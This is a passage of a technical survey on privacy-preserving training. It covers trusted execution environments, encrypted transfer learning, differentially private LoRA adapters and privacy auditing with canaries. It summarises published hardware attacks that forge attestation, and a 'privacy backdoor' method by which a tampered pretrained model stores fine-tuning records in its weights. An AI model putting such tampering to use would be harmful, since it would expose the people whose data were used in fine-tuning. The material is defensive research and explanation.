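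2. Clients that the previous TEE picked at random check the program and the records. An honest auditor signs only one continuation of each history.
3. Once enough auditors have signed, the TEE picks the next auditors at random and adds a new record to the chain.
4. The participating clients check the attestation and send their encrypted updates. The TEE adds the correlated noise and outputs the sum.

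Suppose there are 129 auditors and a continuation needs 86 signatures. Two rival continuations would need 172 signatures between them, so at least 43 auditors would have to sign both. If a tenth of all clients are dishonest, a random group of 129 contains about 13 dishonest ones on average and almost never as many as 43.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough for 10 million clients and 10,000 rounds, with 10% of clients dishonest and another 10% dropping out. Over the whole run, the probabilities of a successful fork and of too few auditors responding are each below 10⁻⁸. The designer adds the fork probability to δ. About one client in eight would serve as an auditor during the run.

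For an audit, a client downloads about 5 kilobytes and sends 64 bytes. To take part in a sum, it downloads about 5 kilobytes and uploads 144 bytes in addition to its update. The trusted auditing code has about 700 lines, excluding libraries and the aggregation code, compared with 2,300 for Nimble, an existing system that protects stored state by replicating it.

These small overheads depend on a trusted party certifying a client list with few fake entries. If only half the clients are reachable, a dishonest server can make sure that half includes all the dishonest ones, which doubles their share to 20% and requires many more auditors. Takagi and Hasegawa calculated the failure probabilities and measured message and code sizes, but did not train a model with the design. Auditors also cannot help if someone can forge the attestation they check.

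### Encryption as a second layer

Google's keyboard programs decrypt people's data inside the TEE, so an attacker who gets into the TEE can read it. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google analytics system that avoids this. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, whereas earlier secure aggregation protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server adds up the ciphertexts, which also adds up the keys that encrypted them. Small committees of phones hold hints for decrypting the total, which has noise added before it is revealed.

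The server runs this protocol inside a TEE, whose attestation shows clients that the server is following the published code. No individual's data appear unencrypted there. If the hardware fails, an attacker who wants to read one person's contribution still has to break the encryption or corrupt enough committee members. But clients would lose the proof that the server is behaving correctly, so attacks with fake clients could become possible again.

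Google announced the system in May 2026 as a way to measure how well classifiers work in Android SafetyCore, a service that supports on-device safety features. The protocol computes sums, while the keyboard system trains on people's text, which its programs must be able to read. The protocol could protect updates that phones compute themselves, but Google would then lose some of the scheduling advantage. The encryption is based on lattices, so engineers should check whether it uses structured lattices, the kind affected by the quantum algorithm announced in November.

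### Attacks on current processors

Google's system uses AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which protect whole virtual machines from the computer that hosts them. Researchers have broken important guarantees of both.

Several attacks published in 2025 placed a small device between a server's memory modules and its mainboard. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the affected processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, and the TEE.fail attack used such patterns to extract secret keys. Fixing this properly requires new hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence of real-world use and that the available software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

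In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD declined to provide mitigations because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD has made exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another physical attack that AMD also considers out of scope.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that memory encryption also fails to prove that data are current. The researchers built a device from about $159 worth of parts that drops selected memory writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were new. On Intel TDX, this let them forge attestation for a virtual machine they controlled. Installing the device takes brief physical access, which a technician, a tampered shipment or a legal order could provide. Forged attestation is especially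 serious for a system like Google's, because phones could accept a fake ledger and encrypt their data to a key that the attacker holds.

Other attacks require no tampering with the memory modules. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can interfere with SEV-SNP as it starts, then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers read and wrote the memory in all 1,000 attempts on a single AMD server chip, whose start-up firmware they had modified. AMD's threat model covers malicious start-up firmware. AMD lists a fix dated August and planned to give server makers the platform update in December. *SKYFALL*, a separate attack, recovers protected data left in the processor's cache.

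Side channels reveal information through timing or patterns of memory access. They threaten the noise as well as the keys, because an attacker who learns the noise can subtract it. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host can infer sensitive data this way, and advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD's *TDXRay* notice gives similar advice and classifies the techniques as known and out of scope. This advice is hard to follow for a large training program, and Eichner and colleagues had not added such protections to their own code.

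Even genuine attestation may come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. None of seven methods for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, because attestation identifies the software but not where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation hosting a machine also endorse it, since machines in guarded data centres are harder to tamper with.

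Guards and endorsements protect well against outside attackers. They help much less if the company that runs the training also runs the data centre, because the guards then work for the party that the hardware is supposed to keep out. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of their system does not fully withstand a malicious data-centre operator. The "untrusted server" in these designs is best understood as one whose software and staff may misbehave but whose hardware remains secure.

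### Dependence on the manufacturer

Clients also have to trust whoever certifies the chips. A manufacturer could certify a fake TEE, and a thief with a stolen signing key could do much the same. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the seed used to derive the attestation key of an older AMD server chip. Someone with that seed could sign false reports, including a false claim that the chip has the latest security updates.

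Eichner and colleagues reply that an attack requires both a hardware flaw and a dishonest or compromised operator who exploits it. Cheu and colleagues likewise assume that the manufacturer and the service provider do not collude. This assumption is still an improvement on trusting the provider alone. Outside review can reduce the risk further. Google published a security assessment of Intel TDX 1.5 that found several vulnerabilities, which Intel then fixed, and no evidence that anyone had exploited them against Google's customers.

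### Whether this is still federated learning

Training on uploaded data counts as federated learning under Google's 2024 definition but would not under its 2019 definition. Supporters of the newer definition can point out that phone owners now have more control in one important respect, because anyone can see which programs may use the data before a phone uploads it. In the earlier system, owners could inspect the software on their phones with some effort but could not verify what the server did.

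The case for the older definition is strongest when a protection fails. An attacker who breaks into the new system's TEEs gets the training text itself, whereas breaking the earlier system's secure aggregation would yield gradients, which are often hard to turn back into text. Anyone who copies the encrypted uploads can also keep them past their expiry date and wait for a weakness in the encryption.

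A hospital that has promised patients that their records will stay on its premises would break that promise by uploading them, even encrypted. It could instead compute updates locally and send only those to a TEE, which Eichner and colleagues also support. A hardware failure would then expose the updates but not the records.

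## Protecting parameters passed on by transfer learning

Transfer learning can expose both the people whose data trained the original model and the people whose data is used to fine-tune it. When a hospital trains a model on its patients and gives the parameters to a clinic, it exposes those patients to the clinic and to anyone who later receives a model built from those parameters. The clinic puts its own patients at risk if it sends features or updates to the model's owner, a cloud service or other clients for help with fine-tuning. Encryption can protect the clinic's patients from these helpers. If the clinic receives readable parameters, however, encryption cannot protect the hospital's patients from the clinic, so the hospital has to add noise before sharing them.

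### Adding noise before the hand-over

The simplest design needs no cryptography beyond a secure connection:

1. The hospital trains the model with clipping and noise, and calculates ε and δ for the whole run.
2. It sends the clinic the final parameters and states whom the guarantee covers.
3. The clinic fine-tunes the model, adding noise of its own if it intends to publish the result.

Fine-tuning is post-processing, so it leaves the hospital's guarantee intact for patients who are not also in the clinic's dataset. For a patient in both datasets, the privacy losses add up. If the hospital trained with μ = 0.5 (ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵) and the clinic with μ = 1 (ε = 4.4), that patient's total is μ = √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12, or ε = 5. Patients often move between a hospital and a nearby clinic, so both institutions should also report the combined figure.

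### Running the source model on encrypted records

The hospital may also want to keep its parameters secret, perhaps because it sells access to the model. Walch, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *CryptoTL*, combine noise for the source data with encryption for the target data:

1. The server trains a five-layer network on its private data, with noise in the gradients.
2. The client turns each of its texts into 768 numbers with a public language model, encrypts them under its own key and sends them to the server.
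3. The server runs its first four layers on the ciphertexts and returns encrypted features.
4. The client decrypts the features and trains its own upper layers on them without encryption.

All training therefore runs at normal speed, and only the pass through the frozen layers needs encryption. Each pass handled two texts and took 1.08 seconds on a notebook, so the 3,467 tweets in one of the test datasets would take about half an hour and require 408 megabytes of uploads. The client has to repeat steps 2 and 3 for every later prediction.

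Walch and colleagues trained the server's layers on film reviews and transferred them to judging whether tweets were positive or negative:

| ε for the film reviews | Accuracy on tweets |
|---|---|
| No noise | 82.7% |
| 33.6 | 81.8% |
| 2.64 | 80.1% |
| 0.829 | 77.2% |
| 0.413 | 66.2% |

The result at ε = 2.64 is encouraging. At ε = 33.6, the formal limit on an observer's odds is about 400 trillion to 1, so the almost unchanged accuracy in that row shows little. Transfer helped most when the client had few records. On film reviews, a network trained from scratch outperformed one transferred from tweets only when it had more than 10% of the training reviews.

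The client can submit any vector and read the resulting features, so with enough queries it could probably train a copy of the server's layers. That would hurt the server's business, but the people in the source data would keep their privacy guarantee, because the copy is post-processing too. The guarantee doesn't cover the client's own texts, so if the client publishes its upper layers, it has to train them with noise.

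### Training the last layer under encryption

A client without the expertise to train a model can outsource the training. Usually, the client runs a public model locally and sends the resulting features to a server, which trains a final layer on them. This protects the client's data poorly. *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites attacks that recovered 50% to 70% of the input words from a language model's features, and an attack on a face-recognition system that succeeded 99.33% of the time.

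In HETAL, the client encrypts the features and labels with CKKS before sending them to the server, which trains the final layer on the ciphertexts. After each pass over the data, the server computes encrypted scores for some held-out records. The client decrypts these scores, measures the error and tells the server to stop once the error has not improved for three passes. The server then returns the encrypted layer, which only the client can decrypt.

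The main obstacle was softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. CKKS can only approximate it with a polynomial, which is accurate only within a limited range. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the largest score grew from 0.38 to more than 100 during training. An earlier system could not cover even the range from −8 to 8, but Lee and colleagues built an approximation that works from −128 to 128. On five datasets of images and text, training took between 9 and 57 minutes with one graphics processor, and encryption lowered accuracy by at most 0.51 percentage points.

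HETAL hides the clinic's records from the server but adds no noise, so anyone who receives the finished layer can attack it. A single layer is the easiest part of a network to protect after training. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with features scaled to length 1 and a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights w, changing one of n records moves the best weights by at most 2/(nλ). With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, that is 0.02, so the client could decrypt the layer and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each weight to get μ = 1. This bound holds only if training reaches the exact optimum. HETAL has no such penalty and stops early, so it would have to add the penalty and train to the optimum before the client could use the bound.

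### Two parties with different attributes

In the cases so far, both sides could apply the same model to their records. Suppose instead that a hospital has laboratory results and diagnoses, a fitness company has movement data but no diagnoses, and only a few hundred people appear in both datasets. Federated transfer learning uses the records of those shared people to connect the two datasets. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2018) proposed the basic protocol in *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework*.

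Each party trains its own network to turn a record into a vector, and both networks produce vectors of the same length. The hospital multiplies each of its vectors by its label, +1 for sick or −1 for healthy, and averages the results. To predict a label for one of the company's customers, the parties multiply this average by the customer's vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. If the hospital has the vectors (2, 1) for a sick patient and (0, 1) for a healthy one, the average is (1, 0). A customer with the vector (3, 5) then scores 3, which predicts illness. Some people have records with both parties. Training adjusts the networks to predict correctly for those whose diagnoses are known, and to make the two vectors for the same person similar.

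Both parties' data enter the gradients, so they compute them under encryption:

1. The parties match the people they share using encrypted identifiers.
2. Each party encrypts the required combinations of its vectors and labels under its own key and sends them to the other.
3. Each party combines these ciphertexts with its own data to get an encrypted gradient for its own network.
4. It adds a random mask and sends the result to the other party, which decrypts it and returns it.
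5. It removes the mask and updates its network.

This encryption can add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers, but it cannot compute a logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the usual error for label y and score s, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), with the polynomial ln 2 − ys/2 + s²/8. The two formulas agree closely when s is near zero. But for a confident and correct score of 6, the true error is 0.002 and the polynomial gives 2.2, so training discourages confident predictions. In their tests on photographs and text tags, the approximation hardly affected the results.

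The second version of the protocol uses secret sharing. Adding shared numbers is easy, but multiplying them requires a triple of random numbers a, b and c, with c = ab, which a third party helps prepare in advance. To multiply 5 by 7 with the triple 2, 3 and 6, the parties reveal only the differences 5 − 2 = 3 and 7 − 3 = 4. The product is 3 × 4 + 3b + 4a + c = 12 + 9 + 8 + 6 = 35, and each party can compute its share of that sum from its shares of a, b and c.

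Secret sharing ran 10 to 100 times faster than homomorphic encryption. In *Secure and Efficient Federated Transfer Learning* (Sharma, Xing and colleagues, 2019), one training step on 500 records took 0.8 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the earlier encrypted version. Adding authentication codes that expose altered shares raised the 0.8 seconds to 1.4. These codes detect a party that cheats during the joint computation, but not one that starts with false data. Walch and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues gave no timings for preparing the triples, which is the more demanding part.

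The gain in accuracy was modest. With 100 labelled examples for recognising photographs of people, the secret-sharing version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.703, against 0.694 for an ordinary logistic regression on one party's data. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

The protocol's definition of security also allows private information to leak. Liu and colleagues call the protocol secure if what one party sees could have come from infinitely many inputs of the other party. If two patients' ages add up to 190, infinitely many pairs of ages fit, yet both patients are clearly very old. A party that submits a vector with a single non-zero entry may also learn the other party's value at that position. Walch and colleagues add that a malicious party can use its partner to decrypt values it should not see. Neither version adds noise, so the parties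 would have to add it to the gradients and predictions to get a differential privacy guarantee.

### Passing on labels by noisy vote

A hospital can also transfer what its model has learned without sharing any parameters. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2016, called private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE). The hospital splits its patients into, say, 250 groups and trains a separate teacher model on each. The recipient supplies unlabeled public records. For each record, the teachers vote on a label, and the hospital adds noise to the vote counts and releases the label with the highest noisy count. The recipient then trains a student model on the labeled records.

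Each patient influences only one teacher and therefore at most one vote. Changing that vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which moves the list of counts by √2. If the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count, 200 questions give

μ = √2 · √200 / 40 = 0.5

or ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. When 200 teachers vote for one diagnosis and 30 for the runner-up, the noise reverses their order only about once in 750 questions. With 120 votes against 80, it does so in 24% of cases. PATE therefore works best on questions where the teachers agree, and the recipient should ask only as many as it needs. The student can answer unlimited questions afterwards at no further privacy loss.

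With only three hospitals and one teacher each, noise of this size would outweigh the votes. Each hospital would have to train many teachers on separate groups of patients. The hospitals could then combine their counts under secure aggregation, each adding a share of the noise, so that nobody sees how any single hospital voted.

PATE protects the patients whose records trained the teacher models, but it doesn't protect the records the recipient wants labeled, which is fine if those records are public. If a clinic wants labels for its own patients, the hospitals must vote on encrypted records, as in *CaPC Learning* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021).

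### Why a public pretrained model makes both protections cheaper

If the source data are public, their owner has nothing to protect, and every party can run the source model unencrypted. Only the small part trained on private data needs encryption and noise. The LoRA adapters mentioned earlier make this part very small. An adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices,

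W = W₀ + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 65,536 values, while W₀ has 16.8 million, so the clients encrypt 256 times fewer numbers. With 4,096 values per ciphertext, an update for the layer takes 16 ciphertexts instead of 4,096. The Euclidean norm of a noise vector grows with the square root of the number of values, so with the same noise per value, the adapter's noise vector has a norm 16 times smaller.

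A pretrained model also starts closer to a good solution, so the added noise is less likely to obscure useful updates. This partly explains why the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier was so much more accurate at ε = 1 than the one trained from scratch.

### Noise and averaging errors in adapters

Adapters create two difficulties of their own, both because the model uses the product BA while the clients send A and B separately. If clients add the noise N_B to B and N_A to A, the product becomes

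(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A

The last term is noise multiplied by noise. If the noise on each value has standard deviation σ, this term has a length of about 11,600σ² in the example layer, while noise added directly to the full matrix would have a length of 4,096σ. Above σ = 0.35, the product of the two noises alone is larger than the noise from perturbing all 16.8 million values directly. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern on a smaller matrix, where the adapter had less noise than the full matrix at low σ and more at high σ. Once this term dominates, doubling σ divides the ratio of signal power to noise power by 16 instead of 4, in line with the scaling that *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) derives.

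*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) treats the noise as less of a problem because the noise terms average to zero and so do not bias the model. This is correct for a single noisy product. But a model that is right on average over many possible training runs can still be poor in the one run the clients carry out.

The other difficulty arises even without noise. Suppose each factor is a single number, one client has B = 1 and A = 3, and another has B = 3 and A = 1. Both products are 3, so their average is 3. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets 2 and 2, whose product is 4. Secure aggregation makes this hard to fix because the server gets only the sums of the factors and cannot compute each client's product. The clients could send the full products instead, but they would lose the 256-fold saving.

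*Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes several remedies. In most of them, the clients train only one factor at a time. For example, if both clients keep A = 2 and one trains B to 1 and the other to 3, the products are 2 and 6, which average 4. Averaging B first gives 2, and multiplying that by A also gives 4.

| Method | What the clients train | Averaging is exact | Where noise multiplies noise |
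|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | Both factors in every step | No | Within each step |
| FFA-LoRA | Only B; A stays at its random start | Yes | Nowhere |
| RoLoRA | B in one round, A in the next | Yes | Across rounds |
| LA-LoRA | B and A in alternate local steps | No | Across steps |
| AS-LoRA | One factor per layer, chosen each round | Yes | Across rounds |

FFA-LoRA is the safest choice for a designer who wants simple aggregation. However, an adapter with a frozen A can respond to only 8 random directions in the layer's 4,096-dimensional input space. FedSVD also trains only B, but the server regularly recomputes both factors from their product.

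Alternating between the factors removes this restriction. The noises still multiply in the accumulated weights, because B keeps its old noise when A receives new noise, but each new gradient is computed from weights that include the earlier noise and can partly correct it. Liu, Miao and colleagues report that, at ε = 1, their method LA-LoRA beat RoLoRA, the best earlier method they tested, by 16.83% in accuracy on a set of small photographs. LA-LoRA can also smooth the noisy gradients by averaging neighbouring values, which roughly halves independent noise. It is not obvious why this would preserve the signal, since the order of a network's internal features is largely arbitrary.

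Kim and colleagues compared four fixed schedules for alternating between the factors and found that none was best on every language task. Their own method, AS-LoRA, chooses for each layer the factor expected to reduce the error more. It scores each factor by the squared length of its gradient, minus a penalty where the error curves sharply. They report gains of up to 7.5 percentage points over earlier federated adapters on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and up to 12.5 points on one of its tasks. They also argue that the choice uses no extra privacy budget because it is post-processing. This is true if the clients compute the scores from gradients that already contain noise, but scores computed from the original gradients would need their own noise.

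### A shared layer that nobody decrypts

*HE-OFT*, a system published in October 2026, avoids averaging adapters. Each client fine-tunes an adapter and a final layer on a public model and keeps the adapter local. The client then encrypts the change in its final layer and uploads it once. The server combines the changes class by class, giving more weight to clients with more examples of a class. The shared layer is never decrypted.

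To ask for a prediction, a client runs the public model on its record, with or without its own adapter, then encrypts the features and sends them to the server. The server applies the shared layer and finds the highest-scoring class under encryption, and the other clients help decrypt the label for the client that asked. In tests with ten clients that each had examples of only some classes, accuracy was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a client on its own. Averaging and decrypting both the adapters and the final layers would have given 71% to 93%.

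Returning only the label makes the model harder to copy. A client that received scores could calculate the shared layer exactly from 769 answers, whereas a client that received only labels needed 12,000 to 200,000 of them to make a copy that agreed with the original 90% of the time. But finding the highest score under encryption is slow. On one processor core, a query took 7 minutes with 4 classes and 29 minutes with 100. The projected times with a graphics processor are 1 and 4 minutes. Such delays may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but hardly for routine screening.

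The system adds no noise for differential privacy. The experiments suggest that the shared layer leaks little, since membership inference attacks using the decrypted layer scored between 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These attacks covered three text tasks and do not guarantee privacy. The server must also be honest, because a dishonest server could have part of the shared layer decrypted in place of a label. Someone who works with the server and repeats the same query about 500,000 times could recover the secret key, so the clients have to limit repeated queries or add much more noise to their decryption shares.

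The paper contrasts this approach with FedAUXfdp, which also needs only one upload per client but relies on noise. FedAUXfdp lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1 and 41.3 points at ε = 0.1. *HE-OFT* argues that differential privacy limits membership inference only when ε is below 0.69, based on a bound of e^ε − 1 on the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A tighter bound, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), limits that gap to 0.46 at ε = 1 if δ is negligible. Noise at ε = 1 is therefore a serious alternative for clients willing to release the model, but *HE-OFT* is a better fit for those who must keep it secret.

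### The dispute over public pretraining data

These savings depend on treating the pretraining data as public. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that data on the web may contain private information. People post things for a particular audience, or post about others without their consent. A model can memorise such text. If a company then fine-tunes the model with ε = 1 and advertises it as private, people may wrongly assume that the guarantee also covers those whose data were used in pretraining.

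In differentially private fine-tuning, ε limits only the privacy loss that fine-tuning adds, and this guarantee holds whatever the pretrained model has memorised. Withholding the noisy fine-tuned model would not remove anyone's data from the pretrained model, which is already available. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not justify calling the result a "private model". A hospital should say that the guarantee covers its patients' records but not the pretraining data. It can also choose a model pretrained on licensed data or on records whose owners consented.

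Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy results carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on web photographs and test on other ordinary photographs, so the private task may contain little that is new. *HE-OFT* offers some support for this concern. On a task with 77 types of banking questions, a shared final layer on the unchanged public model was 20.6% accurate, compared with 68.6% when clients used their own adapters. The public features were not enough on their own, but small adapters closed most of the gap, so public pretraining can help with specialised data too. Hospitals should test a model on records like their own before relying on published accuracy figures.

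A remaining objection is that the best pretrained models are often too large for a hospital to run, so it has to send its records to a cloud service. Noise added during training does not hide the records from that service. Encryption can, but HETAL assumes that the client can run the public model itself. For larger models, trusted hardware is currently more practical than computing every layer under encryption.

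### Pretrained models that store fine-tuning data

An attacker may also have tampered with a pretrained model. According to Hallaji and colleagues, platforms often host several versions of the same network under inadequate rules, and it is hard to tell a harmful version from a legitimate one from its weights. They discuss tampering that causes wrong predictions, but tampering can also be used to steal data. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that an attacker can alter a pretrained model so that fine-tuning writes individual training examples into its weights.

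The method builds on the exact leak from a linear layer. The attacker prepares a neuron that is active for very few inputs. Suppose a patient's record (2, −1) activates it, the bias gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1. Fine-tuning then changes the neuron's weights by (−0.1, 0.05) and its bias by −0.05. Anyone who has both versions of the model can divide the weight change by the bias change to get (2, −1). The attacker also sets up the later layers to produce a very large gradient, so that this one step switches the neuron off and later training does not overwrite the record. The attacker can capture many records by preparing many such neurons.

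Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because a record caught by only one client's neuron survives in the sum. The recipient has several partial defences. It can download the model from the original developer and compare the file's fingerprint with the published one, which exposes changes made by anyone except the developer. It can also keep the fine-tuned weights secret, as *HE-OFT* does with its shared layer, so that the attacker has nothing to compare.

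Freezing A at random values and training only B also reduces the leak. For a single record with input x, each row of B's gradient is a multiple of Ax, which in the example layer reveals 8 linear combinations of the 4,096 input values. If the recipient also trains A, the rows of A's gradient can be multiples of x itself. Freezing A makes reconstruction harder but doesn't rule out membership inference, because even 8 numbers may be enough to test whether a particular person's record was present.

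Adding noise during fine-tuning is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee, and the guarantee holds for any starting model, even a malicious one. However, Feng and Tramèr found that tampering with the model lets an attacker learn almost as much as the guarantee allows. A recipient who does not trust the model's source therefore cannot justify a large ε by the usual argument that real attackers learn far less than this, and should choose ε as if the worst-case attacker were real.

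## Testing the protection with attacks

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, and the program the hospitals run may not implement that algorithm correctly. If a programmer clips updates before weighting them, or forgets to account for the noise lost when clients drop out, training looks normal but the stated ε is wrong. Attacking the finished system can expose such mistakes and show how far realistic attackers fall short of the worst case, but it cannot prove that the system is safe.

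### A test procedure

A test of the three hospitals' system could run like this:

1. Fix what the attacker sees. If the hospitals use secure aggregation with noise shares and the small hospital colludes with the server, the attacker gets every noisy sum plus the small hospital's updates and noise shares. The recipient of a transferred model gets only the final parameters.
2. Build the strongest attack that fits this view, assuming that the attacker knows how the protection works.
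3. Plant canaries, which are test records or test clients designed to be easy to detect. A coin flip decides whether each one takes part in training.
4. Train the model, let the attack guess which canaries took part, and count its errors.
5. Turn the error rates into a lower bound on ε and compare it with the stated ε.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which audits differential privacy libraries, describes the general form of this procedure, in which each of many runs includes or omits a single canary. The canary must match the guarantee, so if ε covers a whole patient with 20 records, the canary must be a patient with 20 records. The procedure tests only what the decrypted results reveal, so the hospitals have to check the encryption separately.

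### From error rates to a lower bound on ε

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the attack correctly answers "present". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it in which the attack gives the same answer. The definition of differential privacy applies to every possible set of outputs, including those that make the attack answer "present". Therefore

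TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack detects 10% of the canaries at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with δ = 0.00001. Then ε is at least ln(0.09999 / 0.01) = 2.30, before any allowance for sampling error. This result would contradict a stated ε of 1 but be compatible with a stated ε of 8.

The same reasoning applies to the answer "absent", as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) explains for guarantees that cover a whole user. In this example, the resulting bound is only ln(0.98999 / 0.90) = 0.10, so the auditor keeps the larger of the two bounds.

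If the system's privacy loss follows the Gaussian curve, the auditor can draw a stronger conclusion from the two error rates, namely that μ ≥ 2.326 − 1.282 = 1.044, which corresponds to ε = 4.6. Here, 2.326 and 1.282 are the points below which 99% and 90% of a standard bell curve lie.

### Sampling error

The auditor only has estimates of these rates. Suppose 1,000 runs with the canary produced 100 hits, and 1,000 runs without it produced 10 false alarms. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact confidence limits for such counts, gives a true-positive rate of at least 8.2% and a false-positive rate of at most 1.8%. With 95% confidence, ε is at least 1.50, rather than the 2.30 calculated from the observed rates. With only 100 runs of each kind and the same observed rates, the limits are 4.9% and 5.4%, so the test can't show that ε is above zero.

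The number of runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an attack can establish. Even an attack that makes no errors in 1,000 runs of each kind gives a bound of only 5.6. To get tight bounds, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) computed error rates over 980,000 models.

Many published audits have a subtler statistical flaw. An attack gives each run a score and labels it "present" if the score is above some threshold. Auditors often try every threshold on the same scores and report the best bound, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits of a system whose true μ they knew. At a nominal error rate of 5%, this practice gave a bound above the true value in up to 19.4% of audits, and collecting more scores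 made the problem worse.

Dorseuil and colleagues then used valid methods to recompute the bounds of five published audits that had this flaw, and the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. The largest drop was in an audit of a system with a theoretical ε of 1, where the average bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of each drop occurs because the valid methods are more cautious than necessary. The simplest way to avoid the flaw is to choose the threshold on some of the runs and compute the bound on the rest.

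### Audits that need one training run

Nobody can repeat a federated training run a thousand times if it takes weeks. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, therefore plant many canaries in a single run and flip a separate coin for each. The attack scores all the canaries, guesses "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, and skips the rest. If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most

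e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1. If the attack makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the best estimate of ε is ln(90/10) = 2.2, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8 with access to every intermediate model. They chose the number of guesses after seeing the results, which creates the same bias as choosing the threshold afterwards. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this type of audit with valid methods and got bounds 13% to 34% lower. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter results from a single run by using the bell-shaped distribution of the scores directly instead of reducing the scores to yes-or-no guesses.

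One-run audits have blind spots that no attack can remove. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate them with three programs that provide no privacy at all:

- A program publishes one randomly chosen record. This is a disaster for one person, but the auditor must also guess about many canaries that left no trace.
- A program usually publishes nothing, but occasionally publishes everything. A single run will probably miss the failure.
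- A program combines all the records so thoroughly that only someone who knows the others can work out the last one. The auditor does not know which other canaries took part, whereas the attacker in the definition of differential privacy knows everyone else's data.

Interference between canaries matters most for federated learning, because the server's sum mixes many updates.

### Canary clients

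Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) reduce this interference in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* by using canary clients that send updates in random directions, scaled to the full clipping length. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the canaries hardly disturb one another or the real clients. The auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. For a canary that never took part, this cosine follows a known bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters, so the auditor needs no extra runs for comparison. The test uses only the aggregate, so the canaries can take part in secure aggregation like any other client.

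The main experiment trained a next-word prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on posts from 341,000 Stack Overflow users, each of whom took part in one training round. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Noise multiplier | Theoretical ε | Estimated ε, attacker sees every round | Estimated ε, attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
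| 0 | Infinite | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

These figures are estimates from fitted bell curves rather than lower bounds, and the figure of 382 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 300. With 1,000 canaries, a 95% lower bound could not exceed 6.24, however badly the system leaked.

The reassuring estimates in the last column apply only if the attacker never sees the intermediate models. In ordinary federated learning, a group of phones can record many of them. Training inside a TEE that releases only the final model would fit the assumption better. The estimates also rose sharply when canaries took part several times, so an audit's canaries have to take part as often as real clients are allowed to.

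*CANIFE* (2022) instead crafts an unusual training example for each audit. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it measured an ε of about 6 for a model with a formal ε of 50. Andrew and colleagues object that the method measures single rounds and extrapolates to the whole run by assuming clients join independently at random, which real systems cannot ensure.

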